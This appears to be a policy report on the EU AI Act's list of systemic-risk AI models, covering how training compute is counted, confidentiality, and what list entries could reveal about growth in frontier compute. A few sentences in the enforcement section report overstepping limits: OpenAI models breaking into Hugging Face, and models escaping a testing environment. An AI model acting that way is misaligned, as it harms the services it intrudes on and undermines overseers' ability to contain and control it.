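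The effect is smaller for language models but can still decide whether a model passes the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the provider trains on one generated token in six, generation takes twice as much compute as the updates. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 1 × 10^24 of reinforcement-learning updates would then total 1.1 × 10^25, but only 9 × 10^24 if the provider left out generation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the compute for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was used after pre-training. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, which involved no such attempts, used about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. Both models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the share in current models may be quite different.

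The Commission and its advisers disagree most clearly about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate any data that another model could reuse. They argue that such data resemble an ordinary dataset, that auditors can't reliably tell which model produced them, and that the compute per useful sample depends on how many samples the developer rejects. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

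Suppose a provider uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and keeps 2 trillion of them. It then trains a model with 60 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the 2 trillion it kept, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the provider counts besides training | Total |
|---|---|
| All the generated data, as in the Guidelines | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
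| Only the generated data it kept | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| None of the generated data, as Erben and colleagues recommend | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the first total passes the threshold. The Guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so the provider could apparently get below the threshold by publishing the dataset. The Commission justifies this exclusion by saying that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but a provider knows which data it generated itself. A provider that buys private data generated by another company's model should count the compute used to generate them, but may not know how large that model is.

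### Distillation and merged models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student's provider may leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data counts. Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and training a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the teacher generated 2 trillion of those tokens, running it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the student's total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

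Distillation can also put a student model above the threshold. In another form of distillation, the teacher processes all the training text and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's processing, and the Commission's general rule seems to cover it. For 20 trillion tokens, that processing would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold.

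Not all lawyers read the rules this way. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, counts the original model's compute, not just the distillation's, when deciding whether a smaller variant is a general-purpose model. The European Commission partly supports this reading, since it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life and mentions distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. If the student is a later stage of the teacher, it shares the teacher's classification and needs no count of its own, but if it is a separate model, the provider can leave out the teacher's training. The Guidelines do not explain how to tell the two cases apart when one company makes both models. When another company trains the student from scratch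 on the teacher's outputs, the student looks like a separate model.

Merging raises a similar question about which compute to count. Suppose a provider trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two specialised versions with a further 2.5 × 10^24 each, and averages their weights. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add both specialisations, giving 1.1 × 10^25. That also seems the natural reading of the Guidelines, which require the provider to include the compute behind the combined weights. Counting the base twice would give 1.7 × 10^25, and counting only one version would give 8.5 × 10^24.

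When a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute used to train each one. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would report 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26, because combining existing abilities need not create new ones. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but had seen no evidence that the practice would become common. The Guidelines, however, appear to require the sum of the compute used for all ten models.

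Discarded runs are easier to handle because the Commission and its advisers both exclude them. An abandoned run counts only if the provider starts a new run from its weights.

### Can capable models stay under the threshold?

Hooker argued in her 2024 critique of compute thresholds that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. Erben and colleagues wrote a response to her, but they report some evidence that supports her argument. Extra training on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers a question, and none of that compute counts as training.

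Erben and colleagues reply that gains like these tend to be narrow. Small models appear to be less flexible than larger ones across subjects, and a good deal of pre-training still seems necessary before techniques that use less compute work well. They also note that developers have tended to use the compute saved by better algorithms to train larger models. This is a good answer for the leading developers, but a weaker one for a company content to match last year's best model at a tenth of the cost.

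Their other reply is that the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, so the threshold only has to identify the most advanced models. For that purpose they recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying capable models below the threshold by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The detailed criteria for designation have been postponed, so this safeguard has had little practical effect so far.

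Distillation is a bigger problem for tracking the scale of training than capable models trained with little compute. A company could train a very large teacher model, use it only for research and sell a student model that stays under the threshold. The list would then omit the largest training run, unless the Commission treated the teacher and student as the same model or decided that the company's use of the teacher had placed it on the market.

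## What the Commission has published and what stays confidential

Commission officials who receive a provider's compute figure must protect commercial secrets. The public list is the only publication of any of the notified information that Article 52 requires, and the requirement is one sentence long.

### What Article 52(6) requires

Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not specify what each entry must contain or where the list must appear. A page of model names without providers, dates or compute figures would satisfy the requirement. If the Commission overwrote the page at each update, earlier versions would survive only if someone outside the Commission had saved them.

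No annex to the AI Act specifies what the list of models must contain, so the Commission can choose the fields. It may publish more than names as long as the additions are not confidential. By contrast, the Act creates an EU database for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Annex VIII lists what a provider must enter, including its name and contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, and whether the system is still on the market.

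Outsiders have few ways to hurry the Commission. The Act's fines apply to providers, not the Commission, and a private person generally cannot sue an EU institution for failing to publish a general document. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot force an institution to act.

### What counts as a secret

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security, so the Commission could withhold information that has no commercial value if releasing it would harm an inquiry. Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete them when they no longer need them. If the Commission applies that rule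 to notifications, it may delete the compute figures it received in 2025 before historians ask for them.

Under Directive (EU) 2016/943, a fact is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The name of a model on sale does not meet this test, but an exact training compute figure often will. When OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, it cited the competitive landscape as well as safety. A developer that has published its figure can no longer claim that it is secret.

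Whether membership of the class can be confidential is a harder question, because listing a model under the compute presumption discloses that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Rivals learn nothing new from this about a leading company's flagship model. They could learn something about a small, cheap model, since a total above the threshold would suggest that the provider had used a lot of compute for synthetic data or reinforcement learning. But the legislators required a public list knowing that the threshold was public, and there could be no list if membership alone were a protected secret. Confidentiality is a much better argument for leaving out an unreleased model, whose existence may be secret.

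In July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules for its new powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, but it contains no rule on publishing the list. Under the regulation, a provider facing a fine may see the documents cited against it only after the Commission has removed other companies' business secrets, and generally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file.

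Under the regulation, the Commission can test claims of secrecy over material that it obtains for formal proceedings against a provider. It can require the company to justify each claim, document by document, and to supply a version that can be disclosed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission must then issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosure. These rules do not apply to an ordinary notification, but a similar procedure for the list would settle a dispute over one entry in weeks.

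### The position on 4 December 2026

Web and news searches up to 4 December 2026 found no official list, no Commission statement of how many notifications it had received, and no provider saying that it had notified the Commission. The searches could have missed an obscure page, but if specialists and journalists had noticed a list, coverage of the AI Office's first months of enforcement would probably have mentioned it.

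The AI Office seems to have a working record of which providers have systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that those with such models received additional questions in August about their safety duties under Article 55. To send the questions selectively, officials needed to know, or at least suspect, which companies had these models. They may have relied on notifications, the previous year's compliance dialogues or public knowledge. The record may list only companies, which would be easier to compile than a list of models because officials would not have to decide what counts as a separate model.

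Officials can also learn of a model that its provider has not reported. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. But the Office does not always know more than the public. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

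| Information | What the AI Office receives or can demand | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Which models have systemic risk | Notifications from providers | No official list found by 4 December 2026 |
| Training compute | The notified estimate and the method behind it | Whatever the provider chooses to disclose |
| Length of the training run | Technical documentation, on request | Whatever the provider chooses to disclose |
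| Number of parameters | Technical documentation, on request | Usually known only for models with downloadable weights |
| EU release date | Technical documentation, on request | The public summary of training content, where there is one |
| Quantity of training data | Technical documentation, on request | A broad range in the same summary |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of these sources. Annex XI of the Act requires all providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source models, to record the computing resources used, the training time, the architecture and the number of parameters. Companies that build products on the model are entitled to a shorter set of documents that does not include compute.

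Under new European Commission rules, the AI Office can also demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure to evaluate what the model can do and whether its provider complies with the law. The weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many operations went into training it, so officials would still need the provider's training records to check a compute figure.

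Researchers have two limited ways to seek the number of notifications. Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the answer to one such question in 2026 put the Office's staff at more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. A member could just as easily ask for the number of notifications. EU citizens and residents can also request Commission documents under Regulation (EC) 1049/2001, but only documents that already exist. The Commission can refuse a request in order to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. A total would be hard to refuse on commercial grounds, because it reveals nothing about any one company.

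### How the Digital Services Act does it

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, provides for a fuller public record. Under it, the Commission designates services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU for the strictest supervision. Article 33(6) of that law and Article 52(6) of the AI Act both require, in almost the same words, that the Commission ensure a list is published and kept up to date. But Article 33(6) also requires the list to appear in the EU's Official Journal, and it has no reservation for trade secrets.

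On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* gives the companies' own figures for monthly users in the EU: about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. The three designations brought the total to 28.

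Anyone can calculate from these figures that ChatGPT's search function had three and a half times as many users as the threshold, while Roblox exceeded it by less than 4 per cent. Outsiders can also measure how long the Commission took. OpenAI had already reported about 120 million users for the six months to the end of September 2025, far above the threshold, and the designation came eleven months after that period ended. Outsiders could not detect a similar delay in listing an AI model, because the notification date is not public.

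The Commission has been more open about large online platforms than about AI models mostly because the two laws differ. The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish their user numbers at least every six months, so the figure is public before the Commission acts. Under the AI Act, companies report training compute only to the Commission. A platform also becomes "very large" only through a Commission decision, which it can announce, whereas most AI models would enter the systemic-risk class without a decision. The Commission's openness about platforms is therefore weak evidence of how much information it would include in a list of AI models.

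OpenAI's published figure of 159 million can be misread because it counts only users of ChatGPT's search function, not all ChatGPT users. A notified compute total similarly leaves out the developer's exploratory runs.

### Which companies the Commission names

The Commission also names the companies that have signed the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. 高 reported that the Commission published the names of more than 180 signatories of a separate voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, within two weeks of the labelling rules taking effect.

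Whether a company has signed the Code of Practice is a poor guide to its training compute, because companies can sign without having a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold or decline despite having one far above it. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, a year after releasing Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the threshold. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. This suggests that xAI had such a model or expected to have one, since it would otherwise have had little reason to sign that chapter, but it doesn't identify a model or a date.

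The Commission was less open about the information requests of August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission did not publicly identify the recipients of the safety requests, although Commissioner Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

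Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, five days later than Mätzler. That is probably when they were announced, since Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed them on 29 August. Outside accounts can therefore confuse the date of an event with the date it became public, even when the Commission has acknowledged the event.

The Commission confirmed its requests without naming any company, cash.ch reported, but by October the press had linked OpenAI and Anthropic to the inquiries. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

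The Commission was more open on 2 December 2026, when it sent information requests under the Digital Services Act about apps that generate fake nude images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported the same day that the requests went to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission can evidently name the recipients of an information request when it wants to. It may have said less in August because it was cautious in the first month of a new power, or because the security questions were sensitive, but neither reason would necessarily apply to a list that the law requires it to publish.

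Even a complete set of the companies that received requests would be a poor substitute for the list of models with systemic risk. The larger group received requests because they had not published training summaries, which are required even for models at one hundredth of the systemic-risk compute threshold.

### Public summaries of training content

The Commission adopted a template for providers' summaries of training content in July 2025. In an announcement reproduced by Malta's data protection authority, IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, the Commission said that the summary would give a comprehensive overview of the data and list the main collections. These summaries are the closest thing to an official public record of individual models. The facts in them that matter for compute research are the date the model was placed on the EU market and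 a size range for its training data.

The ranges are very wide. For text, the template offers a choice between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle range covers a factor of 10,000. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the campaign group Open Future, criticised the AI Office for settling for "broad, approximate ranges" instead of the precise figures the group had proposed.

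A range can still be informative when the number of active parameters is known. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with about 167 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 10^25 FLOP. If the provider of a larger model ticks the top range for text in its summary, the model's training compute must have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided that the model processed all the data at least once.

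Without the number of active parameters, the range is of little use for estimating training compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, almost as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so both models fall in the top range. But V3 uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Meta's total and well below the threshold. Most leading companies do not disclose their models' parameter counts. The range also covers only the size of the dataset, not how many times the model went through it.

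The release dates are more useful, where they exist. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Ireland, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. AIAL had found 39 summaries, evaluated 38 of them, and judged that 20 models lacked one, not counting models with a grace period until 2027. About two-thirds of the models that needed a summary would have had one if each summary covered one model, but some cover several. Google issued a single document for a broad family of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often gave different market placement dates for models in the same family.

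AIAL also had trouble deciding what counts as one model. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL notes that OpenAI may not need a second summary if Luna is the base model for Sol. It intends to treat such pairs as separate models in future, partly because it judges that both pose systemic risk, though this is not an official classification.

Coverage of Chinese developers was especially thin. AIAL found a summary from only one, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei. An official record would add more to what outsiders know about these companies than about others.

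In the months after August 2025, when the AI Office could not yet impose fines, OpenAI, Google and xAI published no training-data summaries that followed the template, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* likewise found that major providers were releasing new models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. By August 2026, when the AI Office could impose fines, AIAL had found documents from all three companies, though it generally graded the summaries C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

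The same companies had to notify the Commission of their largest models during the same year without enforcement. Outsiders could see that the summaries were missing and complain, but they could not tell whether notifications were missing too. Some providers may have been more careful about notifying, since a confidential report to a regulator exposes them to fewer lawsuits than a public account of their training data. But the missing summaries are a reason not to assume that the Commission's file for 2025 is complete.

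### Publishing forecasts in aggregate

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice also produces information about the pace of AI development, because it asks signatories to define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories send these estimates to the AI Office as part of a safety framework. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, with sensitive material removed, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

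One proposal is for the AI Office to anonymise these forecasts and publish them in aggregate. The public would then learn, for example, that the median provider expected to reach its next tier within nine months, but not which company expected to be first. This would be the only official public data on what developers expect of their future models, since a list of models covers only those already trained or planned in detail.

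Anonymity is hard to preserve with so few companies. If five providers' forecasts average 14 months and the average falls to 13 when a sixth company joins, anyone can calculate that the newcomer's forecast is 6 × 13 − 5 × 14 = 8 months, provided the first five have not changed theirs. The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing medians or broad ranges and updating them only once or twice a year.

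It is also unclear what an average would mean, because each company defines its own tiers. Nine months to one provider's next tier may describe a much smaller advance than nine months to another's. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly criticizes the Code, arguing that a provider can meet its requirements "while disclosing little" because providers largely decide for themselves what is relevant, and proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a judgment call, so that officials could compare companies' decisions. Common definitions of risk tiers would make forecasts comparable too.

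Aggregation would work better for compute. FLOP counts are roughly comparable across providers, within the 30 per cent margin and the disputes over what to count, and the AI Office should already hold the figures. It could publish the number of notified models in each tenfold range of training compute without naming the models. Outsiders would probably guess whose models were in the highest range because there are only a few, but they would learn only a range that they could often have estimated themselves.

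## What an entry on the list would say about scale and timing

An entry made under the compute presumption would show that the provider counted more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute under the Commission's rules, but not how much more. Models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP would look the same on the list, although the second took 25 times as much compute. That difference amounts to two years of growth if training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year.

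Heim and Koessler recommend compute thresholds as an "initial filter", a low-effort way for regulators to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. A filter only has to separate models above the threshold from those below it, so how far a model exceeds the threshold matters little at that stage. For someone studying the frontier, however, that distance is most of the information.

### How much the lower bound leaves open

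Past patterns allow a rough guess at how far above 10^25 FLOP a listed model would be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines how developers divided training compute among models of different sizes between 2017 and 2023. When models are grouped into tenfold ranges of training compute, each group received about ten times as much compute in total as the group below it, so each group contained about the same number of models.

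If this still holds and the largest run of a given year takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of that year's models above the threshold would be below 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Ninety per cent would be between 1.2 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^26, a 34-fold range. The typical entry is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which misses more small models than large ones.

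An entry for a model designated under Annex XIII would not give even a lower bound on its training compute. Unless the Commission stated the legal ground for each entry, researchers could assume a model exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if they already had other evidence that it did.

### Why one threshold gives no growth rate

Calculating a growth rate requires two amounts of compute and the time between them. A fixed threshold gives one amount and, at best, one date for each developer. If a company first passes 10^25 FLOP in March 2027, its entry would be the same whether its largest runs were doubling or growing tenfold every year. Entries from more companies don't solve this, since their dates only show when each one reached the same threshold.

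With a second threshold at 10^26 FLOP, researchers could calculate a rate:

annual growth = 10^(12 ÷ months between the two crossings)

| Months between passing 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|
| 12 | 10-fold |
| 14 | 7.2-fold |
| 17 | 5.1-fold |
| 20 | 4.0-fold |
| 24 | 3.2-fold |

An interval of 17 months implies growth of about 5.1-fold a year. With an error of up to three months in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 4.0-fold to 7.2-fold a year.

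The formula also works only if the two crossings come from different training runs. A developer whose first large run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a constant rate over 90 days would pass 10^25 after 1.8 days and 10^26 after 18. Putting those 16 days into the formula gives a meaningless growth rate of about 10^22-fold a year.

Even with separate runs, developers overshoot thresholds by different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26. They appear to have been the first released models above 10^25 and 10^26 respectively. A researcher who knew only the thresholds and release dates would calculate tenfold growth in 23 months, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch's estimates differ 22-fold, or 5.0-fold a year. Over many models and several thresholds these errors would tend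 to average out, but a growth rate based on a single pair of crossings can be far off.

### What the dates could show if growth is assumed

Researchers can use a growth rate from another source to convert the list's dates into rough differences in compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Heim and Koessler's figure was fourfold a year since 2010. The two figures cover different periods and groups of models, so they do not show that growth has sped up.

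The conversion is:

gap in compute = annual growth ^ (lag in months ÷ 12)

Suppose developer A passes 10^25 FLOP nine months before developer B. If training compute grows fivefold a year, A's newest run should be at about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP when B reaches 10^25, since 5^0.75 is about 3.3. The ratio would be 2.8 with fourfold growth and 3.8 with sixfold growth, so a moderate error in the assumed rate has a limited effect on the estimate.

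Errors in the dates have a larger effect. If the listing date could be three months away from the date a researcher wants, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 5^0.25, or about 1.5. With two developers, if each date is off by three months in opposite directions, the true lag could be as short as three months or as long as fifteen, and the gap in compute could be from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

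The calculation also assumes that A follows the industry's trend, and individual companies often don't. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI went from 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok-2 to 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 about six months later, a 15-fold increase. The trend would have given a 2.2-fold increase. The method is more useful for describing a group of followers, whose irregular jumps partly cancel out, than for ranking two companies.

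It is also uncertain how long fivefold growth will last. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It considers runs of more than about nine months uneconomic and expects the leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more or better chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training compute, so the largest runs are taking a rising share of it, which cannot continue indefinitely.

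Company spending gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance as it did a year earlier, so Anthropic's compute would be growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold, on either side of fivefold. But the spending includes serving customers and running experiments, so the check works only if the share going to the largest training run stays about the same.

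Mixing types of date creates a further problem when training runs are getting longer. Suppose a developer starts a new record run every 12 months, each five times the size of the last, and run length increases from 4 months to 5.6 between two consecutive runs. Those runs finish 13.6 months apart, so growth is fivefold a year measured by start dates but 4.1-fold measured by completion dates. A list would mix the two types of date if some entries followed an early notification and others followed a release.

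Every model in the first edition of the list would have the same listing date, whether its provider had passed the threshold in 2023 or a month before publication, and later editions could not supply the missing dates. The leading developers would almost certainly be in that edition, so listing dates would be useful mainly for companies that reached 10^25 FLOP afterwards. For those companies, the precision of the dates would depend on how often the Commission updated the list. With quarterly updates, two developers that crossed the threshold nearly three months apart could be listed on the same day.

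### What the number of entries would measure

A growing list could suggest that the largest training runs are growing too, but the number of entries depends more on how many developers can afford runs above the threshold. Kumar and Manning's model shows why. When compute is divided among models in the way described above, a little calculus gives the number of new models above a threshold in one year:

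number of models ≈ ln(largest run ÷ threshold) ÷ share of the year's training compute used by the largest run

Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP in total on training released models in a year. If the largest run uses half of that (5 × 10^26 FLOP), about 8 models pass 10^25 FLOP. If it uses only 5 per cent (5 × 10^25 FLOP), about 32 models pass. The list would therefore gain four times as many entries when the largest run was a tenth of the size.

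For the same reason, we can't reliably estimate the size of the largest run from a count of models. If 32 new models appeared in a year, the largest run would have been about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it used 10 per cent of the compute, and about 6 × 10^27 if it used 20 per cent. In Kumar and Manning's data, the share was 46 per cent in 2020 and about 10 per cent in 2024. The count is better treated as a measure of how widely the ability to train at this scale has spread.

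#### The forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast these counts in April 2025. They expected the computation used for all AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, which is the average of a 3.4-fold forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, weighted three times as heavily, and the 6.3-fold annual growth in total training compute from 2017 to 2023. They assigned 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They set the size of the largest run by drawing its share at random between 5 and 50 per cent. They then divided all the year's training compute among size ranges measured from the largest run, following the historical pattern, and filled each range with models until its compute ran out. They repeated this 1,000 times.

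| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The table gives median cumulative totals, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. The number of models passing 10^25 FLOP rises each year, from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028, although the cumulative total grows by a smaller percentage each year. Over time, an entry on the list would also tend to indicate a larger training run. On the median figures, about one in six models above 10^25 FLOP is also above 10^26 at the end of 2025, and almost half are at the end of 2028.

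A threshold tied to the largest training run gives very different counts. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, 6 to 8 within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty. The intervals are wide (roughly 6 to 35 models for the factor of ten), but the medians stay flat because the threshold rises with the largest run.

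Kumar and Manning tested the model by "predicting" 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90 per cent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, which seems too generous because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, including the test years, and some of the intervals were very wide. For 2021, the median prediction was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the observed count was 19. The result for 2024, which they left out of the fit, is more encouraging. The forecast was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of the largest run from the data.

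The forecast also depends on how much compute goes to smaller models. When Kumar and Manning shifted compute towards them to allow for gaps in the database, the 2028 median for 10^25 FLOP rose to as much as 359. The tables for two of their other sensitivity tests, one on the share of compute used for training and one on smaller models, are identical in every cell. At least one of those tables is probably a copying error, so neither is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

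#### What has happened since April 2025

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, up from 24 about half a year earlier. That growth is slightly slower than the median forecast of 22 models a year, but within the forecast's range. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. Reports in April 2026 that tens of models would soon pass the threshold are also consistent with the forecast. None of the work that Epoch AI lists between 4 November and 3 December 2026 updates the count, so the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 has not yet been tested directly.

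A month after Kumar and Manning's forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated the number of models from investment in the largest training cluster, the price of computing power, the length of runs and the number of models released each year. Its median is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. Its median for the start of 2030 is over 200. The two forecasts agree partly because both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they would share any error in it.

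Erben and colleagues were much less certain. Their projections for 10^25 FLOP range from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates from August 2025 to August 2026.

A complete EU list would differ from all of these counts. It would leave out models whose developers keep them off the European market, and it might leave out some video generators, which Epoch AI counts. Companies that modify other developers' models could add entries that neither forecast includes.

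### What would break the series

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and removed every model below it, the list would shrink from 77 models to 24 on Kumar and Manning's median figures, without any change in AI development. Erben and colleagues recommended that increase so that the AI Office could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But an increase could help researchers if the Commission kept the old entries with their dates and marked the models that passed the new threshold, because researchers need a second threshold to estimate a growth rate.

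Erben and colleagues also discuss a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known run. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, the list would then gain about 15 models a year almost regardless of how fast compute grew, and the entries would not indicate absolute scale. The threshold would be far more informative. If the Commission raised it from 5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over six months, anyone could calculate that the largest known run had grown 2.4-fold, a rate of almost sixfold a year. But the Commission might know only what companies chose to tell it, and Erben and colleagues warn that developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

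Removing entries would cause a less visible problem. The Commission might remove a model because it had accepted the provider's arguments, or because the provider had withdrawn the model from sale. Suppose a company's first entry dates from March 2027 and its next from January 2028. If the first is removed, the company will seem to have reached the threshold ten months late. If compute grows fivefold a year, a researcher would then put the company's compute at about a quarter of its true level. Saved copies of the list, or a removal date beside each old entry, would prevent this error.

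The way the Commission groups versions of a model would affect the count most. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, and it treats GPT-4o as one model despite its many updates. A list with an entry for every commercial name would be longer than Epoch AI's for the same training runs. If a company sold eight products based on three pre-training runs, switching from an entry per name to Epoch AI's method would reduce its entries from eight to three.

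The Commission may find it hard to apply any method consistently. One framework in the Joint Research Centre's collection of expert studies would use changes in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model, whereas the Guidelines use the amount of compute in the modification. Erben and colleagues also expect some providers to move towards continuous training, in which a model accumulates compute through constant updates, without separate runs to count. The crossing date for such a model could still be exact, but there would no longer be a distinct next model.

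### Which extra details would help most

A compute figure would be the most useful addition to an entry, and even a broad band would help. The table below shows how much each option would narrow the range of possible training compute for a model released in a year when the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the Commission publishes | Range of likely training compute | The same range as months of fivefold growth |
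|---|---|---|
| Only the model's place on the list | 34-fold | 26 |
| A tenfold band, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 8-fold | 15 |
| A band about threefold wide | 2.8-fold | 8 |
| The notified figure, accurate to 30 per cent | 1.9-fold | 5 |

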